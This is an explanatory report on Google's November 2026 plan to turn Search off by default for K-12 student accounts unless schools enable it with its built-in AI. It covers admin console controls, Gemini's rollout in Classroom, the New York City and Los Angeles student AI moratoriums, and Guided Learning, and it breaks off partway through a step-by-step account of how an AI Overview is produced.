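# Google's decision to withhold Search from K-12 schools that disable its AI tools

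## How do schools use Google, and where does AI appear in Google Search?

Google supplies much of the computing in American K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school, roughly ages 5 to 18). It provides the operating system on many of the laptops, the accounts students sign in with, the software teachers use to set and collect work, and the search engine. The search engine now also answers many questions itself, using generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request). In November 2026 Google announced that schools could not keep the search engine without its AI, as Merod reported in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (2026). What a school would lose by refusing depends on how its students reach Google, and on which of Google's AI products are part of Search and which are separate.

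### Accounts and the people who control them

A student at a school that uses Google normally has a managed school account. The school or school district creates the account and can restrict or close it. A district is the local public body that runs a group of schools and chooses their technology. In its guide to AI in education, Google contrasts managed accounts with personal ones, which anyone can open at home. The school's IT administrators run the managed accounts and can limit what students see and do online while signed in.

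Google divides the services available to a school account into two groups. Core Services, such as Gmail, Docs and Classroom, make up Google Workspace for Education, the suite a school signs up for, and they carry no advertising. Other Google products, including Search and YouTube, are outside the suite, and a school needs parental consent to enable them for students.

Administrators manage services through the admin console, a web control panel where they first sort accounts into organisational units. A district might have one unit for elementary students, another for high school students and a third for staff. The administrator then turns each service on or off for each unit. A unit inside a larger one inherits the larger one's settings unless the administrator overrides them. Administrators can also put users from different units into a group, whose settings take precedence over those of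 the units. A district can therefore give a tool to its eleventh graders and withhold it from its third graders without configuring individual laptops. Changes can take up to a day to apply, according to Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*.

Schools use a separate age setting to mark whether a user is under 18, and some Google products behave differently depending on that setting.

Districts vary a lot in how much attention they give these settings. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, surveyed US school systems between January and March 2026 and received 607 responses. In CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), 78% of the smallest districts had only one to three full-time technology staff, while most large districts had fifty or more. A new switch in the console leads to a policy discussion in Los Angeles, but in a small rural district one person may decide on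 it while also handling repairs.

*Chromebook Remorse* (Singer, 2026) describes how McPherson Middle School in Kansas used these controls. The school blocked YouTube and Spotify on its laptops, then stopped students from messaging one another in school Gmail because some were using it to bully classmates. These restrictions did not solve the school's problems with the laptops, and in December 2025 it asked all 480 students to hand back the ones they had been taking home. Before November 2026, Google told Singer that it already turned YouTube off by default for K-12 accounts, so that students could not use it until an administrator turned it on.

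### Chromebooks, Classroom, Docs and Search

The laptops at McPherson were Chromebooks, cheap machines that run ChromeOS, an operating system Google built around its Chrome browser. Lenovo, Acer, Dell and other manufacturers make them, and they cost $300 to $400 on average, according to *Schools across America are quietly admitting that screens in classrooms made students worse off* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Chromebooks mostly use web apps such as Google Docs instead of installed programs such as Microsoft Office, which also saves schools money on software.

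A student doing ordinary homework uses most of the system. The student signs in to a Chromebook with a managed account, which applies the school's restrictions. In Google Classroom, the site where teachers post materials and collect assignments, the student finds the task and then opens a Google Doc to write in. To look something up, the student types a question into Google. Until then, everything on the screen has come from the school or a teacher. The search takes the student onto the open web, and it is also the step where a student who never asked for AI is most likely to encounter it.

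Singer calls Chromebooks the most popular laptops in US schools, but a recent, reliable figure for how many American classrooms work this way is hard to find. The best-known figures are old. Fortune (2017), citing the market researcher Futuresource Consulting, put ChromeOS on 58% of new mobile devices for K-12 in 2016, up from 38% two years earlier, with Windows at 22% and Apple's iOS at 14%. Schools bought many more Chromebooks during the pandemic, and Futuresource counted nearly 16.8 million shipped to schools in 2021, more than double the 2016 number. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a newer figure of 60% for 2025, but this appears to be education's share of the Chromebook market rather than the share of school devices that are Chromebooks.

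Newer figures are available on the related topics of device access and classroom software. In a CoSN survey, 88% of districts reported having a device, of any brand, for every high school student. The share was 90% for middle school, 84% for grades 3 to 5 and 78% for kindergarten to grade 2. ListEdTech, a firm that tracks education technology, put Google Classroom's share of the K-12 market for software that teachers use to run their classes at 31% in May 2026, up from 12% in 2017. That was the largest share, ahead of Canvas at 24% and Schoology at 19%. It probably understates Google's presence in schools, since a district that uses Canvas can still hand out Chromebooks and Google accounts.

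Google's own totals are much larger, but they are less useful for measuring use in the United States because they far exceed the population of American schools. In *Empower educators with tools to transform education*, Google claims that more than 170 million students and educators use Workspace for Education. The company also claims more than 150 million Classroom users worldwide.

The evidence comfortably supports calling Google the leading supplier, but not giving a precise national share. Its lead is also not secure everywhere. Schools in several states are reconsidering the policy of one laptop per child, and Android Authority reports that Kansas City's public schools are switching from Chromebooks to Apple's MacBook Neo. But changing laptops does not by itself change which search engine students use, because Google Search also works on a MacBook.

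### What appears after a student types a query

A Google search used to return a page of links, with some advertisements. Two AI features now surround the links. Grabenstein (2026) describes how these features work in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*.

The first is AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the links. Google's AI writes them from several websites to answer the query. Students do not request them and have no setting to prevent them. A "Web" filter shows only links, but students can reach it only after searching, when the overview has already appeared.

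The second is AI Mode, which has its own tab on the results page, alongside News, Images, Videos and Shopping. Students can converse with an AI there, and it keeps track of earlier questions and answers, so they can ask follow-up questions such as "why did that happen?"

A box for follow-up questions connects AI Overviews to AI Mode. Suppose a student searches for the causes of the French Revolution and gets an AI Overview listing four of them. If the student then types a request in the box, perhaps to turn the list into a paragraph, AI Mode opens automatically and the student is now using a chatbot. Google described this to Grabenstein as a "seamless search experience". The automatic switch is a problem for a teacher who is happy for students to read AI Overviews but doesn't want them using the chatbot.

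Grabenstein reports that neither feature adapts its language to age for users under 18, so a second grader and a high school senior who type the same words get answers written at the same level. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, found that AI Mode was available on any device that could reach Google, including school-issued Chromebooks.

### The Gemini products outside Search

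Much of the confusion in this subject comes from one name. Gemini is Google's family of AI models, the underlying systems that produce text and images. It is also the name of a chatbot app that runs on those models. Common Sense Media describes the AI in Search as a version of Gemini too, so a principal can truthfully tell parents that Gemini is off at the school while students read text by Gemini at the top of their search results. The products differ in where students meet them and in what an administrator could do about them as of late 2026:

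| Feature | Where a student meets it | Control in the admin console |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Above the links in Google Search | None that removes it from Search |
| AI Mode | A tab in Google Search, or a follow-up to an AI Overview | None that removes it from Search |
| Gemini app | Its own website and mobile app | On or off |
| Gemini Notebook | Its own website and mobile app | On or off |
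| Gemini in Classroom | A tab inside Google Classroom | On or off; also needs the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook |
| Gemini in Gmail, Docs and similar apps | Inside the app, often in a side panel | On or off, service by service |

The Gemini app is a general chatbot that replies to requests the student types. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, works from documents the user supplies, such as a chapter or class notes. Google promotes it to schools for making flashcards, visual maps of how ideas connect, and audio versions of written material.

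Gemini and Gemini Notebook come free with every edition of Workspace for Education, for users of any age, according to Google's *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026). Both are Core Services, and Google promises that no human reviews what students enter and that Google does not use it to train its models. Users under 18 get stricter content rules. The first time a young user asks the Gemini app a factual question, the app automatically checks its answer against Google Search. Administrators can also search students' conversations with the app. The AI in Search, unlike the Gemini app, reaches students through a product outside the school's contract.

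Gemini in Classroom offers the same abilities alongside coursework. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that students can use its tab to turn class materials into flashcards, practice quizzes and study guides, get help with math and writing assignments, and generate images. The tab appears only if Gemini in Classroom is on and at least one of the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook is also on.

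The Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and the other apps have their own setting, but turning Gemini off in one app doesn't completely block it from using that app's files. According to Google, if an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive and Docs but leaves it on in Gmail, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they own.

Still, administrators have a setting for everything in the lower four rows of the table. In *Feature Request*, a post on a Google forum, a school administrator describes blocking the Gemini app for students and then looking for an equivalent control for AI Mode, but Google's support staff confirmed that none existed. The administrator complained that students could reach much the same chatbot through a more prominent button on every search page.

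### The "Search and Assistant" switch

Only one switch in the console has Search in its name, and it is listed as "Search and Assistant" under additional Google services. An administrator can set it for everyone or unit by unit. Google Assistant is the company's voice helper, and it does not run on managed Chromebooks. Anyone reading the label would expect turning the switch off to stop students from using Google Search.

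Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that people whose Search and Assistant service is off can still use some Search features, including AI Overviews and Lens, which searches from a picture. Google no longer uses information from their account or saves information to it, and the experience resembles being signed out. A student on a school Chromebook with the service off can still open google.com, type a question and get links with an AI Overview above them.

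The student does lose personal results and the parts of Google Scholar, the search engine for academic papers, that require signing in, such as a saved library. The switch also controls whether Google keeps a history of the student's activity in Search, Shopping, Hotels and Flights, according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Maps, Translate, Books and several other services have separate switches for their own histories. In practice, then, "Search and Assistant" works as a privacy setting. A district could have good reasons to turn it off, but doing so could never keep AI answers away from children.

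Google's instructions do not mention AI Mode, so it is unclear whether students keep the AI Mode tab when the service is off. Common Sense Media found that any device able to reach Google could reach AI Mode, which suggests that they do. The instructions also do not explain whether the under-18 designation counts as information from the account. If it does, turning the service off would make Search stop treating the student as a minor, which a cautious administrator would not want. The same panel lets administrators enforce SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, but SafeSearch leaves the AI features in place.

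A school that wanted to remove Google Search had to block google.com itself, which The Next Web notes administrators could always do. Under the controls due in early 2027, the off setting is meant to block Search too. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's promise that access will be "entirely off" until an administrator turns it on.

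## What happened between Google and schools before November 2026?

Between 2024 and August 2026, Google opened Gemini to younger and younger students, and administrators could refuse it at every stage. Over the same period, Google added AI to Search without letting administrators refuse it. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the country suspended most student use of generative AI. Their rules were hard to reconcile with a search engine that writes its own answers.

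### Gemini reaches school accounts

Google gave teenagers Gemini on their personal accounts in November 2023 but held it back from school accounts, saying it first wanted more feedback from educators and better privacy controls. In June 2024 it offered Gemini to schools too. THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reports that a school or district administrator could enable or disable Gemini in the admin console. Google later dropped the age limit, according to Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*, and schools could then offer the app to children in any grade.

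As schools went back in 2025, Google next announced that it would change the default so that Gemini was on unless an administrator turned it off, but it did not go through with the change. Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, briefly mentions the reversal but does not explain it.

Some administrators wanted a control that Google did not offer. *Feature Request*, an undated forum thread, asks for a way to block AI Mode because a school had requested one. Someone replied that AI Mode was then part of Search Labs, Google's programme for trying out search features with the public, which the console did not cover. They suggested filing a formal request. In the meantime, the school could block the Search Labs addresses on its network or through browser settings, though this might also disrupt ordinary searching. One thread cannot show how many schools wanted the control,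 but Google's support staff had heard the request while AI Mode was still new.

CalMatters reported, in a story LAist carried, that a high school English teacher in Los Angeles noticed students who had struggled all semester suddenly getting A's on tests. He suspected cheating but could not work out how they were doing it until a student showed him Google Lens, which Google had recently made easier to open in Chrome.

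### The June notice and the August switch

Until August 2026, the student version of the Gemini tab in Google Classroom was available only to users aged 18 and over, in practice mostly university students. Google announced in June, around the time of the ISTELive education technology conference in Orlando, that it would lift the age limit. Google's *Launch Guide* (2026), a catalogue of new products, describes the student tab as "now available for all ages". The entry does not say whether the tab is on by default, although the same guide includes this information for administrators about another product, Workspace Intelligence, which is on by default.

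An administrator who followed only Google's other channels that week could have missed the change. On 24 June, Google's official feed for Workspace customers still described the tab as one for teachers and higher education students. The next day, Mennuti (2026) wrote at length about AI in Classroom in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*. The post linked to the launch guide but did not mention that younger students would get the tab.

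On 4 August, Google gave the details in a notice to administrators (2026). The tab would be on by default for students of all ages, starting six days later, on 10 August, on the web and on 17 August on mobile.

The change affected only students who already had the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, and only where Gemini in Classroom had not been switched off. For example, if a district had given the Gemini app to its high school students and left the Classroom setting unchanged, those students would have seen a new tab in August, while third graders without either product would not. Administrators who wanted to exclude everyone under 18 could put those students in a separate unit and turn the tab off there.

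With the Gemini app enabled, a student could now hover over an assignment that was due soon, choose "Learn with Gemini" and get study help based on the class's own materials. Students could also start a Gemini request with the teacher's instructions for an assignment already included. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) describes the change as stretching a permission that districts had given for eighteen-year-olds to cover eleven-year-olds. That probably overstates it, because the eleven-year-olds' own unit had to have Gemini or Gemini Notebook on already, and Google had by then opened the app to all ages. But an administrator who had allowed the separate app had not necessarily agreed to have a chatbot appear alongside assignments.

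The New York Times reported the change on 14 August, four days after it began, and several administrators told the paper they had learned of it only afterwards. SmarterArticles quotes Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, on Google's AI changes generally: "It feels like we're the last to know." Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, told Jiang that he found out from a news story. Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have a policy on when students and teachers may use AI, and Martin's school kept Gemini off because its teachers had not been trained.

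Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected to the pace. Schools normally set aside time for staff to weigh a new tool before students get it, but this time they had to decide almost at once. James O'Hagan, who directs digital equity and library services for a Wisconsin district, objected to the default. SmarterArticles quotes him as saying, "The default should be requiring permission, not automatic adoption."

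According to Jiang, Google replied that the June announcement had given schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn Gemini off whenever they liked. The second point is right, and Gemini differs in this from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The first point is much weaker, because although schools learned in June that younger students could have the tab, they could not learn from the guide's entry or Mennuti's post that it would appear by default. They were told that in the notice of 4 August, which arrived as many of them were preparing to reopen.

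Google was also less restrictive than its competitors. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and administrators can enable it only for those aged 13 or over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. Jiang found that Gemini was the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages.

### The moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles

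On 2 September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of AI within hours of each other. New York City set out its rules in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) and *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) officials explained their policy at a committee meeting, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, and the district confirmed it by email to K-12 Dive.

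| | New York City | LAUSD |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | From classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade; limited use in high school | All |
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, two-thirds of enrolment | About 378,000 |
| Tools | All software with generative AI that students use; companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI tools on district devices |
| Exceptions for students | Assistive technology for disabilities, tools for English learners, career courses | None reported |
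| Teachers' own use | Allowed for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading | Allowed |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| AI in search results | Not mentioned | Officials told students not to interact with it |

Neither of New York's documents mentions Google. The city had been arguing about AI for years before the August switch. It blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then reversed that decision and set up an AI policy office. On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools released new draft guidance. According to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, the guidance sorted uses of AI by risk like a traffic light and put nearly all student use under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. After a public backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed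 the mark".

The September policy was far stricter and covered much more than chatbots. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that city officials planned to turn off the generative AI in roughly 38 other classroom products, including Amira Learning, a widely used reading tool. The city would drop any product whose AI it could not disconnect.

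High school students may still use AI in limited ways. All must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Up to 50,000 can also join one of five pilots, each of which uses a vetted tool and is limited to five classes per school. Students in the pilot of Quill, a reading and writing program, use it for 15 minutes a week. A coalition of parents, educators and outside experts is due to recommend next steps in April 2027.

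Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise and was once a principal in the city, called the plan a "knee-jerk reaction". He argued that richer families would teach their children to use AI anyway, and poorer children would lose out. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants caution about AI in schools, thought the plan was too lenient. She objected to the high school pilots and to screen-time limits that were only recommendations for children above second grade.

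The Los Angeles policy surprised even the people who oversee the district. Everyone had understood that students aged 13 and over could use AI tools at a teacher's direction after a lesson on digital citizenship, and Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* described the rules that way the day before the school board's new AI committee first met. At the meeting the next morning, staff told committee members that students no longer had access. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to say thank you.

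*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators adopted the moratorium on their own authority. They said it followed the spirit of a June board vote, which limited screen time but set no limits on AI. Board member Nick Melvoin did not oppose the moratorium but was uneasy that it "didn't really come from the board". Its end date is less firm than New York's. Officials told the board that it would last until further notice, while the district told K-12 Dive by email that it would last for the 2026–27 school year. The committee is to recommend a permanent policy by the end of that school year.

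LAUSD enforces the moratorium on district Chromebooks with Lightspeed, web-filtering software that blocks any site or app it classifies as an AI tool. Tablets have a comparable filter. The block applies to a personal laptop only when the student is signed in to their district profile, and LAUSD had no policy on using AI for schoolwork at home on such a laptop.

### Other districts and states

No other large district had gone as far by early September. Good Good Good's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026) reported that about half the candidates for Chicago's school board had signed a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms. The pledge did not yet bind the district. Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, though some still allowed approved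 products under a teacher's supervision.

State governments were mostly concerned with screens and devices. According to Klein, more than a dozen states considered bills on school technology in 2026, and seven, including both Republican- and Democratic-controlled states, passed them. Utah banned schools from grading student work with AI, but in June its state education board announced that it was bringing Gemini for Education to public schools statewide.

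### Search under the moratoriums

New York's policy page defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images or other content "in response to a user's instructions". AI Mode fits that definition because students converse with it. It is less clear whether AI Overviews do, because a student who gets one may only have wanted links. City officials had promised to drop other classroom software if they could not disconnect its AI. No administrator could disconnect the AI in Google Search, so the same approach would mean dropping Search altogether, a drastic step. Neither of the city's documents addresses this case.

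Los Angeles had the same problem with its filter, Lightspeed, which could block a chatbot's website but could not block AI Overviews that way without also blocking Google. Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that the district instead told students not to interact with the summaries. That is hard for a ten-year-old to do, and Klein points out that students cannot easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page.

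Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that turning off generative AI schoolwide might be impossible because companies have built it into so many products, including translation and read-aloud tools. He thought districts that announce a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) also said bans might be hard to enforce because Gemini appears in searches on school Chromebooks. Clancy called this "a lazy argument" for not trying, and said restrictions could push companies to remove the worst features. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reported that by late November LAUSD had disabled the summaries on school devices, after previously relying on students to ignore them.

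## What did Google announce on 3 November 2026?

After complaints that Gemini had appeared in Google Classroom before schools were ready for it, Google promised to stop giving students its AI products automatically and applied the same rule to its search engine. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) lists four products that will be off for K-12 student accounts until a school turns them on: Google Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom.

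Chris Phillips, the vice president who runs Google's education business, said in the post that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms" (quoted in Schwartz). *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) quotes him telling The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", so students at a school that refuses AI will not have Search. He repeated the point to the education news site Chalkbeat. According to *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026), a school that "simply wants AI off" has "the choice to not have search on at all".

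### What happens if a school does nothing

Google.com still works when the existing "Search and Assistant" switch is off. The new setting is meant to block Search on student accounts and is off by default.

Google's announcement makes no exception for schools whose students already use Search. If the company applies it literally, a district that doesn't change its console settings will lose Search on student accounts when the change takes effect, even if it has no objection to AI. A large district will probably know in advance, but a small one where a single employee runs all the technology might not find out until a class tries to use Search and can't.

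Google could avoid this by carrying over the choices schools have already made, for example by leaving Gemini on wherever an administrator had deliberately enabled it, but it has not said whether it will. Phillips promised schools more details before the change so that they have time to prepare.

### One switch or several?

Many early reports suggested that a school would have to take all of Google's AI or none of it. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described an "on/off" switch for AI. AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) reported that rejecting Gemini meant cutting students off from Search. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) counted Classroom among the AI tools that a school would have to enable, presumably meaning Gemini in Classroom.

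Ortutay (2026) reported more accurately for the Associated Press, in *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject*, that schools will be able to turn each AI tool on or off individually, but that a school that opts out of AI altogether will also lose Search.

Google confirmed the first half of this later the same day in a post on X, and presented the change as giving schools more choice. Administrators will be able to enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. A school can therefore refuse the Gemini chatbot and keep Search. Google told Ars Technica that its policy had not changed, although some outlets interpreted this as a retreat. It still offered no version of Search without AI.

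There are several switches, and the apparent contradiction comes from the word "AI". When Phillips talked about schools that ban AI, the term included the AI inside Search, but many readers and some headline writers took it to mean Gemini.

Google's clarification did not mention the fourth product, Gemini in Classroom. Its tab still depends on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Google will drop that condition. If it stays, these are the combinations open to a school:

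| What the school turns on | Gemini products | What students get from Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | None | A message from the school that Search is not available |
| Search only | None | Search with AI built in |
| Gemini or Gemini Notebook, but not Search | The ones the school chose, plus the Classroom tab if the school enables it | The same message |
| Search and all the Gemini products | All of them | Search with AI built in |
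| Search without AI | Google does not offer this | Google does not offer this |

The third row follows from Google's statement that the settings are independent, but few schools are likely to want it, because students would have a chatbot that can write an essay but no search engine for finding sources.

Phillips described the message in the first row as coming "from their school". A student who sees it will probably conclude that the school has blocked Google, which is true, but won't learn from it that Google offered the school no AI-free alternative.

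### What changes for a district that restricts AI

New York City and Los Angeles had restricted generative AI on school devices while relying on Google Search for student research. Al Landes, quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026), wrote that the new policy "eliminates that combination" on school accounts.

This is only partly right. Los Angeles could turn Search on in 2027 and leave the Gemini products off. Its students would then be in about the same position as in September 2026, with AI Overviews on the results page and instructions to ignore them. The console never had a setting for Search without AI, so Google is not taking one away.

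Once Search is off by default, someone has to approve the AI. Until now, a district could accurately say that Google had put AI Overviews in front of its students without asking. An administrator who turns Search on will be choosing to give students a product that includes generative AI, perhaps in a year when the district's own rules forbid them to use any. To follow such rules, a district could go without Google Search, or turn it on and remove the AI with other companies' software, which is outside Google's controls.

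### What stays the same, and what Google has not explained

Google Classroom, Docs, Drive and Gmail are not on Phillips's list. A student whose school leaves off all four products on the list can still open an assignment in Classroom, write it in Docs and save it in Drive. Links that a teacher posts should also keep working, since the block applies to Search and not the whole web. The block interferes with homework only when the student needs to find something without a link.

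The list also omits the Gemini features inside Docs, Gmail and similar apps, which have their own settings. Google may intend "Gemini" to cover them, but it hasn't said so. An administrator who wants no AI at all would be wise to check those settings too.

Several other questions matter a good deal in practice:

- **Signed-out searching.** The new rule applies to student accounts. A student on a school Chromebook is normally signed in, so the block should work there. On a shared Windows computer in a library, a student might open a browser without signing in to Google and get ordinary Search, AI Overviews included. Google has not said whether the new control will deal with this.
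- **Personal accounts.** A school does not manage the account a student opened at home, and the announcement does not extend to it. The same child could lose Search at school at three o'clock and have it back, AI and all, on a phone by five past.
- **Staff accounts.** Google's wording covers students only, which suggests that teachers will keep Search. A teacher who projects a results page onto the classroom screen would then show the AI Overview to students whose own accounts cannot open Google.
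- **Different grades.** Google has not said whether administrators can set the new Search control by grade, as they can most services. New York City, which has stricter rules up to 8th grade than in high school, would need to.

### How Guided Learning is meant to work

In the same post, Google announced that it is bringing Guided Learning, a setting it launched in Gemini in August 2025, to Search and Classroom. The setting coaches students through a problem with questions and small steps instead of supplying the answer.

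Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Meltzer that developers normally train AI models to do work for people, but students learn only by doing the work themselves. Guided Learning is supposed to make the model leave that work to the student.

Google's systems first infer from a student's Search query whether it is a request for "certain types of homework help". If so, Search takes the student through the topic or problem step by step. Phillips gave the examples of a student who pastes in a complex physics problem and one who asks for help writing a book report. Both would see prompts to help them think, rather than being taken directly to the answer.

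Suppose a student pastes in this question: "Maya throws a ball straight up at 12 metres per second. How high does it go?" An ordinary AI Overview could simply answer that the ball rises about 7.3 metres, and show the working for the student to copy. Guided Learning would be expected to go more like this:

1. Search recognises a homework problem and asks what the ball's speed is at its highest point. The student has to realise that it is zero, because the ball stops for an instant before falling.
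2. Search asks what slows the ball down. The student answers gravity, which takes away 9.8 metres per second of speed every second.
3. Search asks for an equation that connects the starting speed, the final speed, gravity and the height. If the student is stuck, it might offer a hint. The equation is v² = u² − 2gh, where u is the starting speed, v the final speed, g the pull of gravity and h the height.
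4. The student puts in the numbers, 0 = 12² − 2 × 9.8 × h, and works out that h is 144 ÷ 19.6, or about 7.3 metres.

These questions are an example, and Google's model might generate different ones. The student gets the same number as before, but has to work out the physics to reach it.

In Classroom, the student starts from the assignment instead of a search box. Gemini in Classroom can already use the materials a teacher has posted, so if Maya's ball problem were on a worksheet and the class had learned to solve such problems using energy, the coaching could in principle follow that method. Questions that students ask from inside an assignment are also almost certainly about schoolwork, so Gemini has less to infer than in Search, where the same question might come from curiosity.

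That guess is the weak point of the Search version. A student who types "maximum height formula" and then uses a calculator has asked for help with the same homework, but the query looks like a request for a fact. A student might search for "causes of the French Revolution" for an essay or after watching a film. Google has not published its rule for telling homework questions from other searches, and a student who wants a quick answer has good reason to look for wording that avoids the coaching.

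Another problem is that students may be able to leave the coaching once it has started. In August 2026, Common Sense Media found that students could easily switch out of Guided Learning in the school version of Gemini. Meltzer reports that Gemini will now operate in Guided Learning mode when a school turns it on, which would be a considerable improvement only if students can't switch out of that mode. The larger of the two trials Google cites on whether the method helps students learn tested it in Gemini, not in Search (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

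### Does Guided Learning replace AI Overviews?

Reports disagree about this, and the difference matters to any school deciding whether to turn Search on.

Phillips writes that Guided Learning appears when Search detects a homework request. The post doesn't cover other searches, so a student who looks up the French Revolution out of interest might still get an AI Overview. Meltzer instead reports that Guided Learning will replace AI Overviews whenever students search on school accounts. According to Landes, schools can choose between the consumer style of Search, with AI Overviews and AI chat, and a Guided Learning mode that runs on Gemini. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) also describes two modes, neither of which removes AI completely.

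These accounts may be compatible. The pilot could use the homework trigger, and the later controls could let an administrator choose Guided Learning for all searches instead of open-ended chat. This is a guess, because most schools have not seen the product and Google's published description supports only the narrowest version.

A district that mainly worries about students copying answers might be satisfied with a Guided Learning mode, especially if it keeps them out of AI Mode's open-ended chat. A district with a moratorium would still have a problem, because Guided Learning is generative AI that converses with the student. That makes it a clearer fit than an AI Overview for New York's definition of what students up to 8th grade may not use.

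### When the changes happen

Google announced everything at once but is introducing it in stages:

| When | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 November 2026 | Guided Learning starts to appear in Classroom | Worldwide, at schools that had already enabled Gemini |
| Later in November 2026 | Guided Learning in Search begins as a pilot | Selected US schools |
| The following months | The Search pilot expands | Other school districts |
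| Early 2027 | The four products go off by default | United States first |
| No date given | The same controls | Other countries |

"Early 2027" is less firm than it sounds. Google gave that date to The New York Times, but in its post it promised only more specifics "in the coming months". CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reported that the controls would go worldwide, beginning in the United States, but that Google had not yet set a date. Both reports can be right if Google has chosen an approximate time but not an exact date.

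The August arrangement continues until the controls arrive, so a school that wants the Gemini tab gone from Classroom in December 2026 has to turn it off itself. Some news outlets wrote in headlines that Google "turns off" AI for schoolchildren, which could lead a principal to think it had already happened.

Early 2027 falls in the middle of the school year that the two largest districts' moratoriums cover, before the groups advising those districts are due to report. Both districts will therefore probably have to decide whether to turn on Google Search before they have settled their positions on AI.

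On 13 November, *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that schools unwilling to have AI Overviews would still lose Search altogether. The controls had not yet taken effect, so Google could change them before any student saw the message.

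## Can Google Search be separated from its AI?

Google says it withholds Search from schools that refuse AI because "Search and AI are deeply integrated". That is true of the AI that interprets queries and ranks pages, which schools with moratoriums are not asking Google to remove. They object to AI-written text, which is much less integrated, since Google already leaves it out of many results pages. Outsiders can't easily judge how much work it would take to offer schools results without that text as a supported product.

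### Google's case

Google has said little in public about why integration should prevent a school version. Its older documents supply most of a fuller argument.

An AI Overview depends heavily on Google's search engine. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised Gemini model writes the overview using the systems that rank web pages, along with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The model also does some traditional search work, such as finding good pages to support its summary. Google applies SafeSearch and its spam protections to both the summary and the links.

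Google also considers the answer part of what a search engine is for. It reports that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls them a "core" feature like knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that appear when someone looks up a city or a famous person. TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* reported that Google announced at its 2026 developer conference that "Google Search is now AI Search". On this view, a school that wants Search without AI Overviews wants an older and worse product.

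Google could add that no version of Search would be free of AI. It has used machine learning to rank results for about a decade, and in 2019 it added a language model called BERT to help interpret queries. Google's example at the time was a search about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needed a visa. Its older software gave too little weight to the word "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Removing this kind of AI would make Search worse for everyone, including children.

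This is a reasonable argument, but it combines three claims:

- AI helps Google interpret queries and rank pages.
- Google has built AI Overviews and AI Mode into the results page.
- Google will not maintain a version of Search without them.

Search could need AI to rank pages without needing it to write summaries. Google could also decide not to support a version without summaries even if they were easy to remove. The ranking claim is correct but matters little to the schools' request, because New York City's definition of generative AI covers content that AI creates in response to a user's instructions. Software that only ranks existing web pages doesn't obviously fall under that definition.

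### From a query to an AI Overview

Suppose a student types "why is the Dead Sea so salty" into Google. Google does not publish every detail of what happens next, and some of the steps probably overlap, but in outline the process is this:

1. Long before the student searches, Google's software has copied web pages into an enormous index. An AI system called SpamBrain helps to keep spam out of the results.
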